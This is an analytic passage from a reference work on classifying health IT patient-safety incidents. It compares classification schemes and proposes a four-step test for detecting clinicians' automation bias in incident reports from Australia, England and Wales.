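| Workflow and communication | The processes that get care to the patient | 35 |
| Human-computer interface | Everything users see, touch or hear | 29 |
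| People | Developers, users, IT staff and anyone else who interacts with the technology | 20 |
| Internal organizational features | Policies, procedures, work environment and culture | 6 |
| External rules and regulations | Federal and state rules | 2 |
| Measurement and monitoring | Processes for evaluating the effects of health IT | 1 |

The counts add up to 207 because 70 of the investigations involved two or more dimensions. Meeks and colleagues also assigned each case to a single phase: unsafe technology (74 cases), unsafe use (25) or a failure to use technology to monitor safety (1). Assigning a phase requires much the same choice as classifying a problem as technical or use-related, whereas a case can have several dimensions.

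One case shows the advantage of coding incidents on several dimensions. A pharmacist made an entry error while approving a diuretic, a drug that makes the body shed water, and the system displayed a dose warning. Staff knew that this warning was often wrong, and the pharmacist overrode it. The nurse, unaware that the approved dose differed from the prescribed one, gave the larger dose. Meeks and colleagues described the case as an interaction of software, interface, people and workflow. Coding it only as "wrong input" would have been accurate but would have left out the unreliable warning that made the error easy to miss.

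The study had much better evidence than most. Analysts and human factors specialists spent about 30 days on each incident, checked system logs and tried to reproduce the problem with test patients. Their accounts were two to four pages long. An analyst with a three-sentence narrative could hardly identify a shared false-alarm problem or a hidden link between two programs. Meeks and colleagues did not publish a kappa, because they wanted to describe the concerns rather than only classify them, so it is hard to tell whether another team would have assigned the same dimensions.

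### General schemes and the Finnish classification

WHO's International Classification for Patient Safety covers incidents of every kind. It has fields for the type of incident, the patient's outcome, how staff detected the problem and what contributed to it. Health IT usually appears as a contributing factor. Analysts can therefore compare software incidents with falls or infections, but the classification captures little about how the software failed.

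Jabin (2026), in *Health Information Technology–Related Loss of Central Surveillance Data*, coded one event under the WHO classification and four other schemes. The central monitoring system in a Swedish heart intensive care unit had lost its server connection twice, at about 11 a.m. and 1 p.m. No alert warned the staff, who noticed only at 4 p.m., when they tried to review the recordings. Under the WHO classification, this was mainly a documentation or information incident. Under a scheme derived from Magrabi's, it was a loss of system availability. Using the sociotechnical model, Jabin also identified the missing alert, the lack of a backup and the dependence on the IT department as factors. Jabin notes that all five codings indicated system failure rather than staff error. But one researcher did all five, so their agreement is weak evidence.

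AHRQ's Common Formats include health IT categories. Sparnon and Marella considered using them in Pennsylvania but found too little detail in the narratives. Many of the Mayo Clinic's reports were also too vague for Wyatt and colleagues to classify by cause, even though its reporting forms were generally based on the Common Formats.

The Finnish classification is for hospitals with advanced, nearly paperless record systems. Palojoki and colleagues began with eight error types, including "failure to heed a computer-generated alert", and ended with 13 main classes. They tested the classes on incident reports from the six months after a university hospital began installing a new system. The largest classes were interface problems (22.5%), problems in the system's medication section (20.8%) and usability problems (17.1%). Downtime accounted for 1.9% of the reports.

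Unlike the other classes, the medication class identifies a part of the software rather than a cause. The team created it for incidents that clearly came from the medication section but had no identifiable root cause. This avoids guessing at a cause, but a hospital could not fix anything based on the classification alone.

Wyatt and colleagues compared classification schemes most directly, by having one reviewer apply four of them to the same 80 event reports. The reviewer could classify 86% of the reports with the sociotechnical model and 86% with a simple division into safe technology, safe use and monitoring. The Magrabi classification worked for 61%, and a list of safety concerns by Sittig and colleagues, merged with local categories, worked for 36%. Every scheme could classify at least 99% of 140 help desk tickets, to which staff had added notes about the cause and the solution. The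 failures on event reports therefore had more to do with information missing from the reports than with gaps in the schemes.

Broad schemes also have an unfair advantage in a coverage test. The three-part division put 92% of the tickets in one category, "complete/correct use", so it barely distinguished between them. The Mayo team chose to develop the scheme with the lowest coverage because its categories addressed why an event happened. They thought the Magrabi classification focused too much on what happened, and they found its long list cumbersome.

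### The information value chain

The information value chain describes how information from a computer can affect a patient. A clinician interacts with the system, receives information, makes a decision and starts a care process such as ordering a drug, which may change the patient's outcome. The systematic review *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records* uses the chain to explain how health records might improve care, but the same steps apply when the information is wrong.

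Each step depends on the previous one and none is certain to follow. For wrong information, the chance of harm is roughly

P(harm) = P(wrong information received) × P(wrong decision | information) × P(wrong care | decision) × P(harm | care)

In the Dilantin case, the nurse opened the cabinet, saw "diltiazem" on the screen, decided to follow the screen instead of the handwritten sheet, and gave the drug. The patient's blood pressure then fell. This chain of events separates the nurse's decision from the pharmacy's earlier entry error, which had its own chain. It does not explain why the wrong drug was on the screen, so an analyst needs another scheme to classify the source of the problem.

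### One duplicate order under three schemes

*Understanding the Limits of Patient Safety Classification Systems*, a 2026 essay by Jabin, gives the example of a physician who enters a medication order in a computerized order entry system. The system accepts the order twice because of the interface design and workflow constraints. Someone finds and corrects the duplicate before it causes harm. Jabin notes that this could count as a medication error, an entry mistake, a workflow issue or a software design problem. Applying the definitions from three classification schemes gives roughly the following codes.

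| Scheme | Likely code | Apparent cause | Obvious response |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO classification | Medication incident, with software as a contributing factor | An error in prescribing | Review prescribing practice |
| Magrabi classification, 2012 | Wrong input, software functionality, or both | The physician's entry or the software's failure to block it | Train physicians or add a duplicate check |
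| Sociotechnical model | Interface, software, workflow and people | A screen and a way of working that made repetition easy | Redesign the screen and the ordering process |

All three codings are defensible. The Magrabi classification can record both causes only if the coder assigns more than one code. Warm and Edwards allowed only one code per incident, so the coder would have to choose between the physician and the software.

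The later Australian version could change the classification again. Its example of a local configuration problem is a decision support system that lets someone order a duplicate drug, so a coder who followed it would probably classify the event as technical. A hospital that switched versions could record fewer use problems without any change in its software or staff.

### Jabin's four limits

Jabin argues that better categories cannot fully solve such problems, because any classification must turn a complicated process into separate, comparable units. The essay describes four things that get lost or distorted.

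Fragmentation is easiest to see in the duplicate order. Coding separates the interface, the workflow and the physician's action into different factors, although the risk came from their combination. Coding also loses how the incident developed over time. The record may show when someone found the duplicate, but not the design decisions and workarounds that preceded it.

A third limit is that classification can hide how widespread a fault is. If several wards share a configuration, each may file its own report of a duplicate order, and a database may count these as unrelated incidents instead of one hospital-wide fault. Finally, classification can make "use error" seem normal. A physician's click is easier to observe and name than a poor fit between a screen and a task, so it tends to become the explanation even when nobody intends to assign blame, and hospitals then retrain staff instead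 of changing the screen.

Jabin's essay contains no new data, and some of the four limits are easier to overcome than others. Assigning several codes to each report reduces fragmentation, and the Veterans Affairs study also counted which dimensions occurred together. A shared identifier for linked events would help with scale. Jabin accepts that such features help but maintains that they cannot remove the basic trade-off. This seems right for the time course, though classification is only partly responsible. A nurse who writes a report soon after an event seldom knows how the IT department configured the system two years earlier, so the history is often missing before anyone assigns a code.

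The strongest argument for classification is that no one can compare thousands of narratives without categories. A hospital that read each report as a unique story would struggle to notice that duplicate orders had doubled after an update. Jabin calls classification "indispensable" for surveillance, learning and governance. The essay advises treating codes as a partial account and combining them with methods that preserve context. Jabin's *A qualitative, multi-framework methodology for analysing health information technology–related patient safety incidents* proposes combining classification with an analysis of workflow and of themes in the narratives. This approach takes much more time per report, so it suits a small number of serious or puzzling events better than a whole database.

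### Using the schemes to study reliance

None of these schemes has a code for automation bias, but some are more useful than others for finding reports in which it may have played a part.

The Magrabi classification is probably the best for searching a large collection, because a search can combine two of its codes. A display error together with a failure to look at the complete record, as in the Lovenox case, may indicate a commission error. "Not alerted" together with a software problem may indicate an omission error. In one Pennsylvania report with both of those codes, respiratory therapists learned of new orders eight hours late because the system could not alert them, and the patient missed two doses of each drug. But the report does not mention anything else the therapists should have checked, so the problem may have been only the missing alert.

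"Not alerted" is also hard to classify. Its number places it with errors in retrieving information, which are use errors, but Wyatt and colleagues describe it as a "failure of computer to alert". Magrabi, Ong and Coiera, in *Health IT for Patient Safety and Improving the Safety of Health IT* (2016), give a clearer example of reliance, in which a clinician prescribes the wrong drug because they mistakenly assume the system will warn of any interaction. They discuss it under system use and attribute such errors to users who are unaware of a system's limits. An analyst who looked only at technical problems could miss these cases.

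The sociotechnical model is better for explaining why people trusted or ignored a system, if someone has investigated the event. Meeks and colleagues found 17 cases of "hidden dependencies", in which one part of a record system affected another without the user's knowledge. In one, a template drew on data from a remote site, and the user did not know that network delays had left the data incomplete. Accepting an incomplete template looks careless in a short report, but much less careless if the screen did not show that data were missing.

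The Finnish classification usefully gives alarm problems their own subcategory, which holds 29 of its 73 usability reports. But the subcategory combines missing, incomplete and wrong alarms with alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding because there are too many alarms. A clinician who counts on an alarm that never comes trusts the system too much, while one who dismisses a correct alarm may trust it too little. An analyst studying automation bias would have to reread all 29 reports to separate the two problems.

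The WHO classification and the Common Formats are mainly useful for comparing health IT events with other incidents and recording harm in a standard way. They help little in judging reliance. The value chain helps most with that because it separates what the clinician received from what the clinician decided. If a report says only that a wrong dose appeared on the screen and the patient received it, the chain shows that the clinician's decision is missing, and the analyst can ask the hospital about it.

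## Deciding whether a report shows automation bias

No published study of incident reports appears to have coded automation bias as its own category and counted the cases. Redwood, Rajakumar and colleagues came closest in *Does the implementation of an electronic prescribing system create unintended medication errors?* (2011). They examined 485 medication incidents that staff at a large English hospital reported over five months, and judged that 73 would not have happened without the electronic prescribing system. In some of the 73, a patient had the same drug on order both as a regular medicine and as a single dose. The researchers blamed these duplicates on either the move from paper to electronic prescribing or over-reliance on the software to flag them.

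The paper does not give the number of cases for each explanation, and it classifies all of the duplicates as "technical slips or lapses", a group of 23 incidents. It defines a slip as a failure of attention and a lapse as a failure of memory, so neither term describes a prescriber who expects the software to catch duplicates.

Other sources mention over-reliance only as a worry, or not at all. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (Taylor, 2025), a preliminary look at reports in Pennsylvania's system, lists over-reliance among concerns earlier writers have raised about AI. *Electronic Health Records Continue to Lead to Medical Malpractice Suits*, from the Michigan State Medical Society, covers 216 malpractice claims involving electronic records. Its top user-related issues include copying and pasting, alert fatigue, training, and order entry workarounds, but not over-reliance.

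### The nearest existing codes

Five codes in the Pennsylvania version of the Magrabi classification come close to describing automation bias. Sparnon and Marella added one of them, for misread information.

| Code | What it records | What else automation bias would require |
|---|---|---|
| Not alerted | The system gave no alert about something the user needed to know | The user was counting on an alert and had another way to find out |
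| Didn't look | The user did not consult the information | The user skipped it because of what the system displayed or failed to flag |
| Did not look at complete record | The user read part of the record and missed the rest | The part the user read was wrong or incomplete, and the user took it as enough |
| Misread or misinterpreted | The user saw the information but misunderstood it | The display itself was wrong, which is unusual for this code |
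| Failure to update data (default left unchanged) | The user left a wrong prefilled value in place | The user accepted the value as a suggestion and did not simply overlook it |

"Not alerted" describes what the system failed to do, and the other four codes describe what a person did or failed to do. None of them records the person's reason, which distinguishes automation bias from other errors. In one Pennsylvania report, a prescriber ordered acetate for a patient's intravenous feeding by typing it into a free-text box for instructions. The box was not linked to the ingredient list, and the pharmacist who verified the order missed the acetate. Sparnon and Marella accurately coded this partly as a failure to look at the complete record, but the code would be the same whether the pharmacist assumed the computer's ingredient list was complete or was just skimming.

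The codes are therefore useful for choosing which narratives to read, but their total would not be a count of automation bias. That total would also be small, since each of the first four codes appeared in fewer than 30 of the 3,099 reports.

### A reading test in four steps

The following test is this reference's own. It combines published definitions of automation bias, and nobody has yet tried it on a large set of reports. A report shows automation bias if:

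1. The system's output was wrong, or a warning that should have come did not.
2. The user acted on the output, or failed to act in the absence of a warning.
3. Other information that would have shown the error was available to the user at the time.
4. The narrative supports reliance on the system better than it supports a slip, lack of knowledge, workload or having no practical means to check.

The first three steps follow the definitions from Skitka and colleagues' aviation experiments, which *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) summarizes. In those experiments, an error counted as commission or omission only if other evidence pointed to the right answer. An omission error also had to happen because the automated tool gave no prompt, and step 4 comes from this causal requirement. Alberdi and colleagues also cite a definition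 of reliance that excludes coincidence, so an operator who would have done nothing anyway has not relied on a silent alarm.

The experimenters made sure that step 3 held by telling participants that the automated tool sometimes failed and that every other instrument was completely reliable. A nurse with a screen and a handwritten sheet isn't told how reliable either one is.

Coders should apply the test to one person and one decision at a time, because a single event often involves several people and decisions. "Output" includes anything the system displays, even if a colleague typed it. ISMP observes that users tend to forget how much of the information on a device depends on what someone entered. In the Dilantin case, the cabinet screen was wrong only because of a pharmacy entry, but it still counts as wrong output for the nurse.

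Step 1 is hard to apply when the output was accurate but the user took it to mean more than it did, as when consumers treated a home ECG device's normal rhythm reading as proof that they were not having a heart attack. Coders should agree on how to treat such cases before they start. Missing warnings are hard to judge for a different reason, because the analyst has to know what the system should have done. *MDEF-AI*, a 2026 framework for evaluating clinical AI, points out that when an AI tool gives no warning, there is no logged output, so a diagnosis missed as a result is recorded as the clinician's omission.

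### Why the fourth step usually stays open

Most narratives that reach step 4 don't have enough detail to decide it. A reporter can describe a wrong screen and a wrong dose without knowing why the person using the screen accepted what it showed. Other explanations are just as poorly documented. Sparnon and Marella suspected that poor training, interruptions and multitasking were behind many of their reports, but they could code these only if the narrative mentioned them. A report that doesn't mention an interruption is therefore weak evidence that there wasn't one, and coders should not choose reliance just because the narrative gives no other explanation.

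Some reporters give reasons for an error. *Factors contributing to medication safety incidents observed by community pharmacists* (Lohtaja, Schoultz and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 461 prescribing errors that Finnish pharmacists had noticed and found contributing factors in 80% of them. These included general busyness (45 mentions), heavy workload from staff shortages (31), and personal factors such as lack of knowledge or skill (48). In one case, a rushed doctor did not check the patient's vaccination status and prescribed a vaccine that the patient had already received. Here, workload seems a likelier explanation than automation bias. In another, a prescribing error followed when the doctor's software and the Finnish Medicines Agency's list differed on whether short- and long-acting metformin were interchangeable. This looks more like reliance on wrong output, but it is unclear from the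 published description whether the doctor had any reason to consult the agency's list.

A heavy workload can lead people to rely on a tool, so it is not always an alternative explanation to reliance. Alberdi and colleagues describe an argument by Wickens and Dixon that busy operators may know a tool is unreliable and still choose to depend on it, to save their attention for other tasks. Coders should treat workload as evidence against automation bias only if it left the person no practical way to check the system's output, or if it explains the error without that output having contributed.

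Reports that cite a lack of knowledge need similar care, because the doctor may not have known that two drugs interact, or may have relied on the software, wrongly assuming that it would catch interactions.

Research by Alberdi and colleagues on computer-aided detection, in which software marks suspicious areas on mammograms, gives further reasons for caution. False prompts take time to examine and can keep a reader from finishing the search. A cluster of obviously false prompts can also lead the reader to dismiss a correct one nearby. In both cases people do worse with the computer than without it, even though they have not trusted it too much. The researchers also found automation bias effects among readers who said they mistrusted the software, so a clinician's stated distrust of the system in a report does not rule out reliance on it.

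Given how often step 4 stays open, a yes-or-no code would force coders to guess. Three grades are more honest:

- **Stated:** steps 1 to 3 are met, and the reporter says that the person went by the system, or describes a choice that shows it.
- **Consistent with:** steps 1 to 3 are met, but the narrative does not settle the reason.
- **Cannot tell:** the narrative leaves out something needed for steps 1 to 3.

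If any step clearly fails, the decision was not automation bias. "Stated" does not mean proven, because reporters can be wrong about causes. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* gives the example of a report that attributes an injury to a device when an analyst's error caused it.

Many reports will likely have to be classified as "cannot tell". *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) covers 429 reports on devices that use AI. In 148 of them (34.5%), the researchers could not determine whether the AI had contributed at all, and determining whether a person relied on it is harder.

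An analyst who can reach the people involved should ask them. In *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers*, prescribers themselves raised the possibility of over-relying on order entry systems. Better report forms would also help. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 proposal for AI incident reports, includes fields for the system's output, the user's response and the action that followed. These would usually settle steps 1 and 2, but step 4 needs a further question, such as "What did you expect the system to do?"

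### Three Pennsylvania cases

Three reports that Sparnon and Marella published show how the test works on ordinary narratives. The Dilantin nurse is included for comparison.

| Person and decision | Step 1: wrong output or missing warning | Step 2: acted accordingly | Step 3: other information available | Step 4: reliance fits best | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse who followed the cabinet screen (Dilantin) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stated |
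| Nurse who signed the enoxaparin order | Yes | Yes | Probably | Open | Consistent with |
| Staff who ordered, dispensed or gave ampicillin | Yes | Yes | Unclear for each person | Open | Cannot tell |
| Therapists who missed the respiratory order | Yes | Yes | None mentioned | Open | Cannot tell |
| Nurses who acknowledged the respiratory order | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Open | Cannot tell |

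In the enoxaparin (Lovenox) case, an interface moved the start date to the next day and the nurse signed off on the order without checking it. The reporter faults the nurse for not confirming the entry, which implies there was something to confirm it against. But the nurse might have trusted the date on the screen, overlooked it, or not known how to correct it with the system's "Add Dose" function. Even a statement that the nurse assumed the order was right would leave some doubt, because the nurse may have trusted the pharmacist rather than the software.

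In the second case, a patient with a penicillin allergy received ampicillin, which is a penicillin, and went into shock. Staff had written the allergy on some order sheets and "soft" coded it into the hospital's Meditech record system, but nobody had linked it to the pharmacy's drug dictionary. The reporter apparently meant that the allergy was recorded in a form the pharmacy software could not match against drugs, so it could not show a warning.

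The narrative doesn't show that everyone was waiting for an alert. It doesn't identify who ordered, dispensed or gave the drug, or which of them saw a sheet with the allergy on it. The prescriber may have had a sheet without the allergy. The nurse may have seen the word "penicillin" and not connected it with ampicillin. Step 3 has to be answered separately for each person, and the narrative doesn't give enough detail to answer it for any of them.

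In the respiratory case, which Sparnon and Marella coded "not alerted", the therapists found out about the new orders only from a list of overdue orders that someone ran at the end of the shift. If they had no earlier way to find out, step 3 fails and they had no chance to show automation bias. If they could have opened the order list at any time but had stopped doing so because they expected alerts, the case would look more like automation bias.

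The nurses in that case acknowledged the orders on the computer but did not tell the therapists. Redwood and colleagues mention a known tendency to assume that entering data is the same as communicating it to the rest of the team. If the nurses assumed the system would pass the orders on, they were the ones relying on it, and a coder who looked only at the people who received no alert would miss this. But the narrative fits equally well with a nurse who meant to phone the therapists and forgot.

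### Errors that fail the test

Mistyping a dose as 100 instead of 10 is a slip, not automation bias. It fails step 1 because the system had given no wrong output before the error and displays exactly what the person entered. But if a nurse later has a reason to doubt the 100 and gives it anyway because the computer displays it, the nurse's error may well meet all four steps.

Overriding a correct alert is also not automation bias. It fails step 1 because the system was right and the person did not follow it. The pharmacist in the Veterans Affairs diuretic case did this, but the nurse who then gave the approved dose needs a separate assessment.

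Software can also cause an error without anyone relying on it. Redwood and colleagues describe staff who gave patients the wrong medicines because alerts had interrupted and distracted them.

The source of the misleading information also matters. In one Pennsylvania report, an emergency department nurse found no record of an antibiotic dose on the physician's paper order sheet and gave the drug. The previous nurse had already given it and recorded it in the computer. As in an omission error, the second nurse took missing information as evidence that nothing had happened, but the information was missing from the paper sheet, and the computer record was correct.

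Redwood and colleagues found the same inference with the media reversed. In 36 of their 73 incidents, an electronic signature for a dose was missing. Sometimes the nurse who gave the drug said the system had not registered the signature. Some of the nurse's colleagues checked with them, but others assumed the patient had missed the dose and sometimes gave it again. If the first nurse could still be reached, the second nurse's decision to repeat the dose meets steps 1 to 3 and should be rated at least "consistent with".

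### The danger of hindsight

The person who writes a report and the coder usually both know how the event ended, so they can easily overestimate how obvious the error was. A short narrative puts the wrong screen and the correct sheet in adjacent sentences, although the clinician may have seen them an hour apart among dozens of other items. This affects Step 3 most, because coders gradually come to treat information that was available somewhere in the hospital as if it had been available to the nurse. Jabin (2026), in *Why health information technology safety problems remain invisible*, notes that once harm occurs, attention often shifts to the final action and away from the long-standing conditions that made the system vulnerable.

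Coders are more likely to feel that someone should have checked when the harm was severe. This effect is likely to be strongest for the ampicillin case, the only one of the 3,099 Pennsylvania reports to involve significant harm. Hiding the harm score and the last sentences of the narrative until the coder has answered steps 1 to 3 would reduce the effect. Coders can also list what the person could see when making the decision and quote the words that support each item.

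It also helps to estimate how long routine checking would have taken. If the interface in the enoxaparin case changed one start date in 2,000, and comparing each order with its source took 30 seconds, a nurse would have to spend nearly 17 hours checking to find one error. Alberdi and colleagues call this kind of reliance "normative", meaning that it is a rational response to a tool that is nearly always right. They object to the word "complacency" partly because it implies a judgment of the operator. A coder can record that a nurse relied on the screen without implying that the nurse was careless.

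### Settling disagreements between two coders

Two people should code each report, because step 4 depends so much on judgment. Only one analyst coded the Pennsylvania reports, and only one researcher coded the Finnish pharmacists' reports. In Redwood and colleagues' study, a clinical pharmacologist and a nurse worked independently and discussed their differences. Borycki and colleagues, in *Integrating Human Patterns of Qualitative Coding with Machine Learning*, had two researchers code each passage and resolve disagreements by discussion.

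Discussion works well when one coder has missed a sentence, but if the report contains no such sentence, the more senior or more confident coder may simply prevail. Coders should therefore record an answer and a supporting quotation for each step before they compare grades. In the ampicillin case, one coder might choose "consistent with" because the allergy was written on order sheets, while the other chooses "cannot tell". The first coder would then have to quote words showing that a particular person had one of those sheets. The report contains none, so the weaker grade should stand.

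If both coders cite the same words but interpret them differently, a third reader can decide the case, preferably someone who knows the software. Researchers should keep the original codes and publish how often the coders agreed on each step before discussion. Low agreement on step 3 suggests that the coders need to know more about what users can see on their screens. Low agreement on step 4 more often means that the narratives don't contain the answer, which more training won't fix.

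The published count should list each grade separately. Suppose that 200 reports, each with one decision to grade, include 6 graded "stated", 50 "consistent with", 90 "cannot tell" and 54 that fail the test. Then 6 reports show automation bias on a strict reading and 56 on a generous one. If all 90 undecided reports also involved automation bias, the total would be 146.

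## National incident data from Australia and England

The main Australian and English studies counted technical and use problems, not automation bias, so any sign that users relied on the software has to come from the few narratives the studies published. The counts are still useful to an analyst, partly because they show how much the results depend on whom the researchers asked and where the reports were sent.

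### Two Australian collections

The first study, *An analysis of computer-related patient safety incidents*, used a voluntary reporting database that covered one state and held 42,616 incidents from 2003 to 2005. The researchers' search returned 123 incidents. After removing duplicates and unrelated reports, they had 99, or about one in every 430 incidents in the database.

Those 99 incidents involved 117 problems, of which 55% were technical and 45% were use problems. Information input accounted for 31% of the problems, general technical faults for 24%, and transfer and output for 20% each. In their later book chapter, Magrabi and colleagues gave 117 as the number of incidents rather than problems.

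Technical problems mostly delayed the start or completion of clinical tasks (70%), while use problems mostly led to rework (78%), meaning someone had to repeat a task. This makes sense because a crashed system stops work, whereas a wrong entry lets it continue until somebody notices. The rework also suggests that somebody caught most of the reported use problems, since a clinician who accepts a wrong dose from the screen and is never corrected causes neither delay nor rework.

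In the study, 26 incidents (38%) had a noticeable consequence but no harm, and 23 (34%) had no noticeable consequence. Both percentages imply a total of about 68 incidents, so roughly a third of the 99 reports apparently had no usable information about the outcome.

The later study, of general practice, collected new reports rather than using an existing database. Researchers asked 87 general practitioners (GPs) across Australia to report IT incidents online or by telephone between May 2012 and November 2013. The GPs reported 90 incidents, according to Macquarie University's *IT problems in general practice could be putting patient safety at risk*. All 90 had an observable effect on care, and they included near misses and cases of harm.

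The 87 doctors reported nearly as many incidents in 19 months as the first study found in a whole state's database. Asking directly about IT evidently brings in reports that a general form does not. But doctors who join such a study may be unusually alert to software faults, so their figure of one incident per GP can't be taken as the rate for general practice.

Medications and the practices' administrative systems were the most affected. Some problems were unique to computers, such as errors introduced by routine software updates, new versions of drug databases or the transfer of records between software packages. A single such fault could affect many patients. Other errors, such as prescribing for the wrong patient after a distraction, also happen on paper, but the researchers thought IT made them more likely.

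In one finding that comes close to automation bias, structured electronic notes were so easy to open that some GPs did not check records that were harder to reach. This could be an omission error if the electronic notes were incomplete, but the GPs may also have been saving time without particularly trusting the notes.

### Harm in England's national programme

England's National Programme for IT, a government effort to computerize the health service, had a dedicated IT safety team. *Clinical safety of England's national programme for IT* (Magrabi, Baker and colleagues, 2015) analyzed all 850 events that the team managed between September 2005 and November 2011.

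| Outcome | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 574 | 68% |
| Observable effect on care delivery | 205 | 24% |
| Near miss | 36 | 4% |
| Harm to a patient, including three deaths | 22 | 3% |
| No noticeable consequence | 11 | 1% |
| Complaint | 2 | Under 1% |

The researchers identified 1,606 problems in these events, nearly two per event, and classified 92% of them as technical. They also counted 191 large-scale events, which affected at least ten people or more than one IT system. The large-scale events disrupted care about twice as often as the smaller ones (39% versus 20%).

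The study's best-known finding is that use problems were four times as likely as technical problems to result in harm, "25% versus 8%". A reader could easily take this to mean that a quarter of all use problems harmed someone, but the totals rule that out. If 8% of the roughly 1,480 technical problems had led to harm, there would be about 118 of them, or more than five for each of the 22 harmful events. The percentages make sense only as the share of use problems among all problems, which was 25% in harmful events and about 8% in the rest. The "four times" is an odds ratio, which these shares reproduce apart from rounding:

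odds ratio = (0.25 / 0.75) / (0.08 / 0.92) ≈ 3.8

The published value is 3.98 (95% confidence interval 1.90 to 8.34). The width of that interval implies that the harmful events involved about 40 problems, of which only about ten were use problems.

That makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the way events reached the team could still account for much of the difference. An engineer can report a faulty interface before it affects any patient, and the large number of hazards suggests that this happened often. A wrong entry is usually discovered through a particular patient, often after something has gone wrong. The finding therefore doesn't show that a typical use problem is more dangerous than a typical technical one. It also isn't a finding about automation bias, because use problems include typing errors and other slips.

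### A check from Wales

Warm and Edwards tested the same classification on Welsh reports that others had collected for other purposes. The reports came from the National Reporting and Learning System (NRLS), then the national database for England and Wales. Welsh staff reported 149,532 incidents that occurred between January 2009 and May 2011. Only 228 were in the category "IT/telecommunications failure/overload", and 149 remained after Warm and Edwards removed duplicates and reports unrelated to health IT.

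The classification covered 87% of the reports from a system not used to develop it, but the sample tested little beyond its technical categories, since 77% of the reports described technical problems and only 10% described use problems. Access problems, often with mobile devices, accounted for 38 incidents, and slow or unavailable systems for another 22.

Warm and Edwards thought staff had probably filed most human errors by their effect on the patient. If missing data in a record led to a wrong dose, for example, the report would be in the medication category, which Warm and Edwards did not search. They suspected serious harm was filed elsewhere too, because none of the 149 reports recorded more than low harm. Only one of the reports came from general practice, compared with 90 from the 87 Australian GPs.

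A 2017 systematic review, mentioned in Macquarie University's *Research to improve IT systems in healthcare*, provides better evidence that the use categories apply in other settings. The review's 34 studies required no new categories for IT problems, information errors or contributing factors. Published studies probably exclude many of the vaguest reports, though, so this was an easier test than coding a hospital's raw reports. British Columbia has since built the classification into its provincial incident system.

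### Reading the narratives

The blog post *GP Computing Systems Seem To Not Be Delivering Quite As Well* (2015) quotes a news report by Alice Klein that describes some cases from the Australian GP study. One GP prescribed clomiphene, a fertility drug, instead of the antidepressant clomipramine because of the software's autocomplete function. Another prescribed glimepiride, which lowers blood sugar, instead of the blood pressure drug trandolapril after a "software mismatch". That patient went into a hypoglycemic coma and needed intensive care.

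The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB) investigated the best-documented English case. A four-year-old girl who weighed 15.2 kg needed the blood thinner dalteparin at 100 units per kilogram twice daily. The prescriber correctly calculated a dose of 1,520 units and rounded it down to 1,500, but the electronic order was for 15,000. The hospital had recently extended the prescribing system from its adult wards to children. The prescriber had picked an adult strength from a "quick list", and the system filled in a dose that the prescriber then had to replace by hand. The system did not flag the overdose. The girl received five doses over three days, which contributed to bleeding around her brain.

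The table applies the four-step reading test to these cases and to one of the Welsh reports, in which a dental patient's file contained three X-rays that belonged to other people.

| Person and decision | Step 1: wrong output or missing warning | Step 2: acted accordingly | Step 3: other information available | Step 4: reliance fits best | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP who prescribed clomiphene | Yes | Yes | Yes | Open | Consistent with |
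| GP who prescribed glimepiride | Probably | Yes | Unclear | Open | Cannot tell |
| Prescriber of the dalteparin | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Not automation bias |
| Staff who gave the dalteparin | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Open | Cannot tell |
| Dental staff who found the X-rays | Yes | No | Yes | No | Not automation bias |

In the clomiphene case, the GP knew which drug was needed and could see the name on the screen, so the case meets step 3. The GP may have trusted the completed entry or may not have looked at it. In a third Australian case, more clearly a slip, a GP chose chloramphenicol eye drops instead of ear drops from adjacent lines of a menu. The menu had suggested neither, so the case does not meet step 1.

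The dalteparin prescriber meets the first three steps, but HSIB describes the unaltered dose as inadvertent. Someone who has just calculated 1,500 units is unlikely to take 15,000 as good advice, so a lapse fits better than automation bias. The staff who gave the five doses are more likely to have shown automation bias, because they had an apparently valid order and no warning. A coder grading their decisions would need to know whether the staff could see the child's weight and the recommended dose per kilogram.

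*Clinicians were oblivious to incorrect logging of test dates*, an English case study by Appleton, Sadek and colleagues, attributes an error to trust. It examined software that dated blood tests by when a GP requested them instead of when the sample was taken. If a GP changed a patient's statin dose and ordered a cholesterol test for the following month, the result would appear to come from before the change. The practices installed the software in October 2010, and by January 2011 only two had noticed the fault. Practice managers at first blamed the doctors and had them retrained.

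A GP who had ordered a test for next month had good reason to doubt a result dated today, so step 3 is met for that GP. The evidence of trust is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because Appleton and colleagues interviewed practice staff who had identified the fault, not those who had missed it. Their clinical examples also illustrate what could go wrong rather than describe identified patients, so there is no individual decision to grade.

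Missing output can mislead in a similar way. Pulse (2025), a magazine for British GPs, described software that removes a drug from the repeat prescription view and lists it as a past prescription. A GP who assumed the repeat view was complete could fail to renew a drug the patient still needed. The drug would still be in the record, but a coder would have to find out why the GP had not looked there.

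Larger collections of narratives have the same weakness at step 4. A study of how nurses work around electronic medication systems drew on 3,440 reports from a keyword search of an Australian incident system in January 2021. The researchers wanted to include only cases in which a nurse departed from best practice to get past a barrier. The reports did not give enough detail about the nurses' reasons, so the researchers had to widen their definition to any deliberate act that made the record differ from the drugs actually given.

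### What the two countries collect now

England replaced the NRLS in 2023 with the Learn from Patient Safety Events service (LFPSE). According to NHS England's *LFPSE* user guide, staff can record incidents, risks, outcomes and examples of good care. They could record a hazard such as the adult "quick list" as a risk if someone noticed it before it led to an overdose. NHS England's *LFPSE event question flow v12.4* (2026) includes questions about when someone detected an incident and what staff did immediately to reduce harm. The answers could help an analyst find errors that somebody caught, but they would not show whether anyone had relied on a screen.

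Software incidents can also be reported to the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA. In *Electronic Prescribing and Medicines Administration Systems*, the MHRA asks health professionals to use its Yellow Card scheme for incidents involving software, apps and AI intended for a medical purpose, and mentions dosing errors in particular. An analyst looking for another case like the dalteparin overdose should therefore search both collections and check for duplicates.

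Comparisons over time are risky during the change from NRLS to LFPSE. NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* warns that the old and new datasets differ by design, and most records come from acute hospitals. A rise in reported digital incidents across those years could easily reflect new questions on the form. NHS England paused its official statistics during the transition and resumed them in April 2025.

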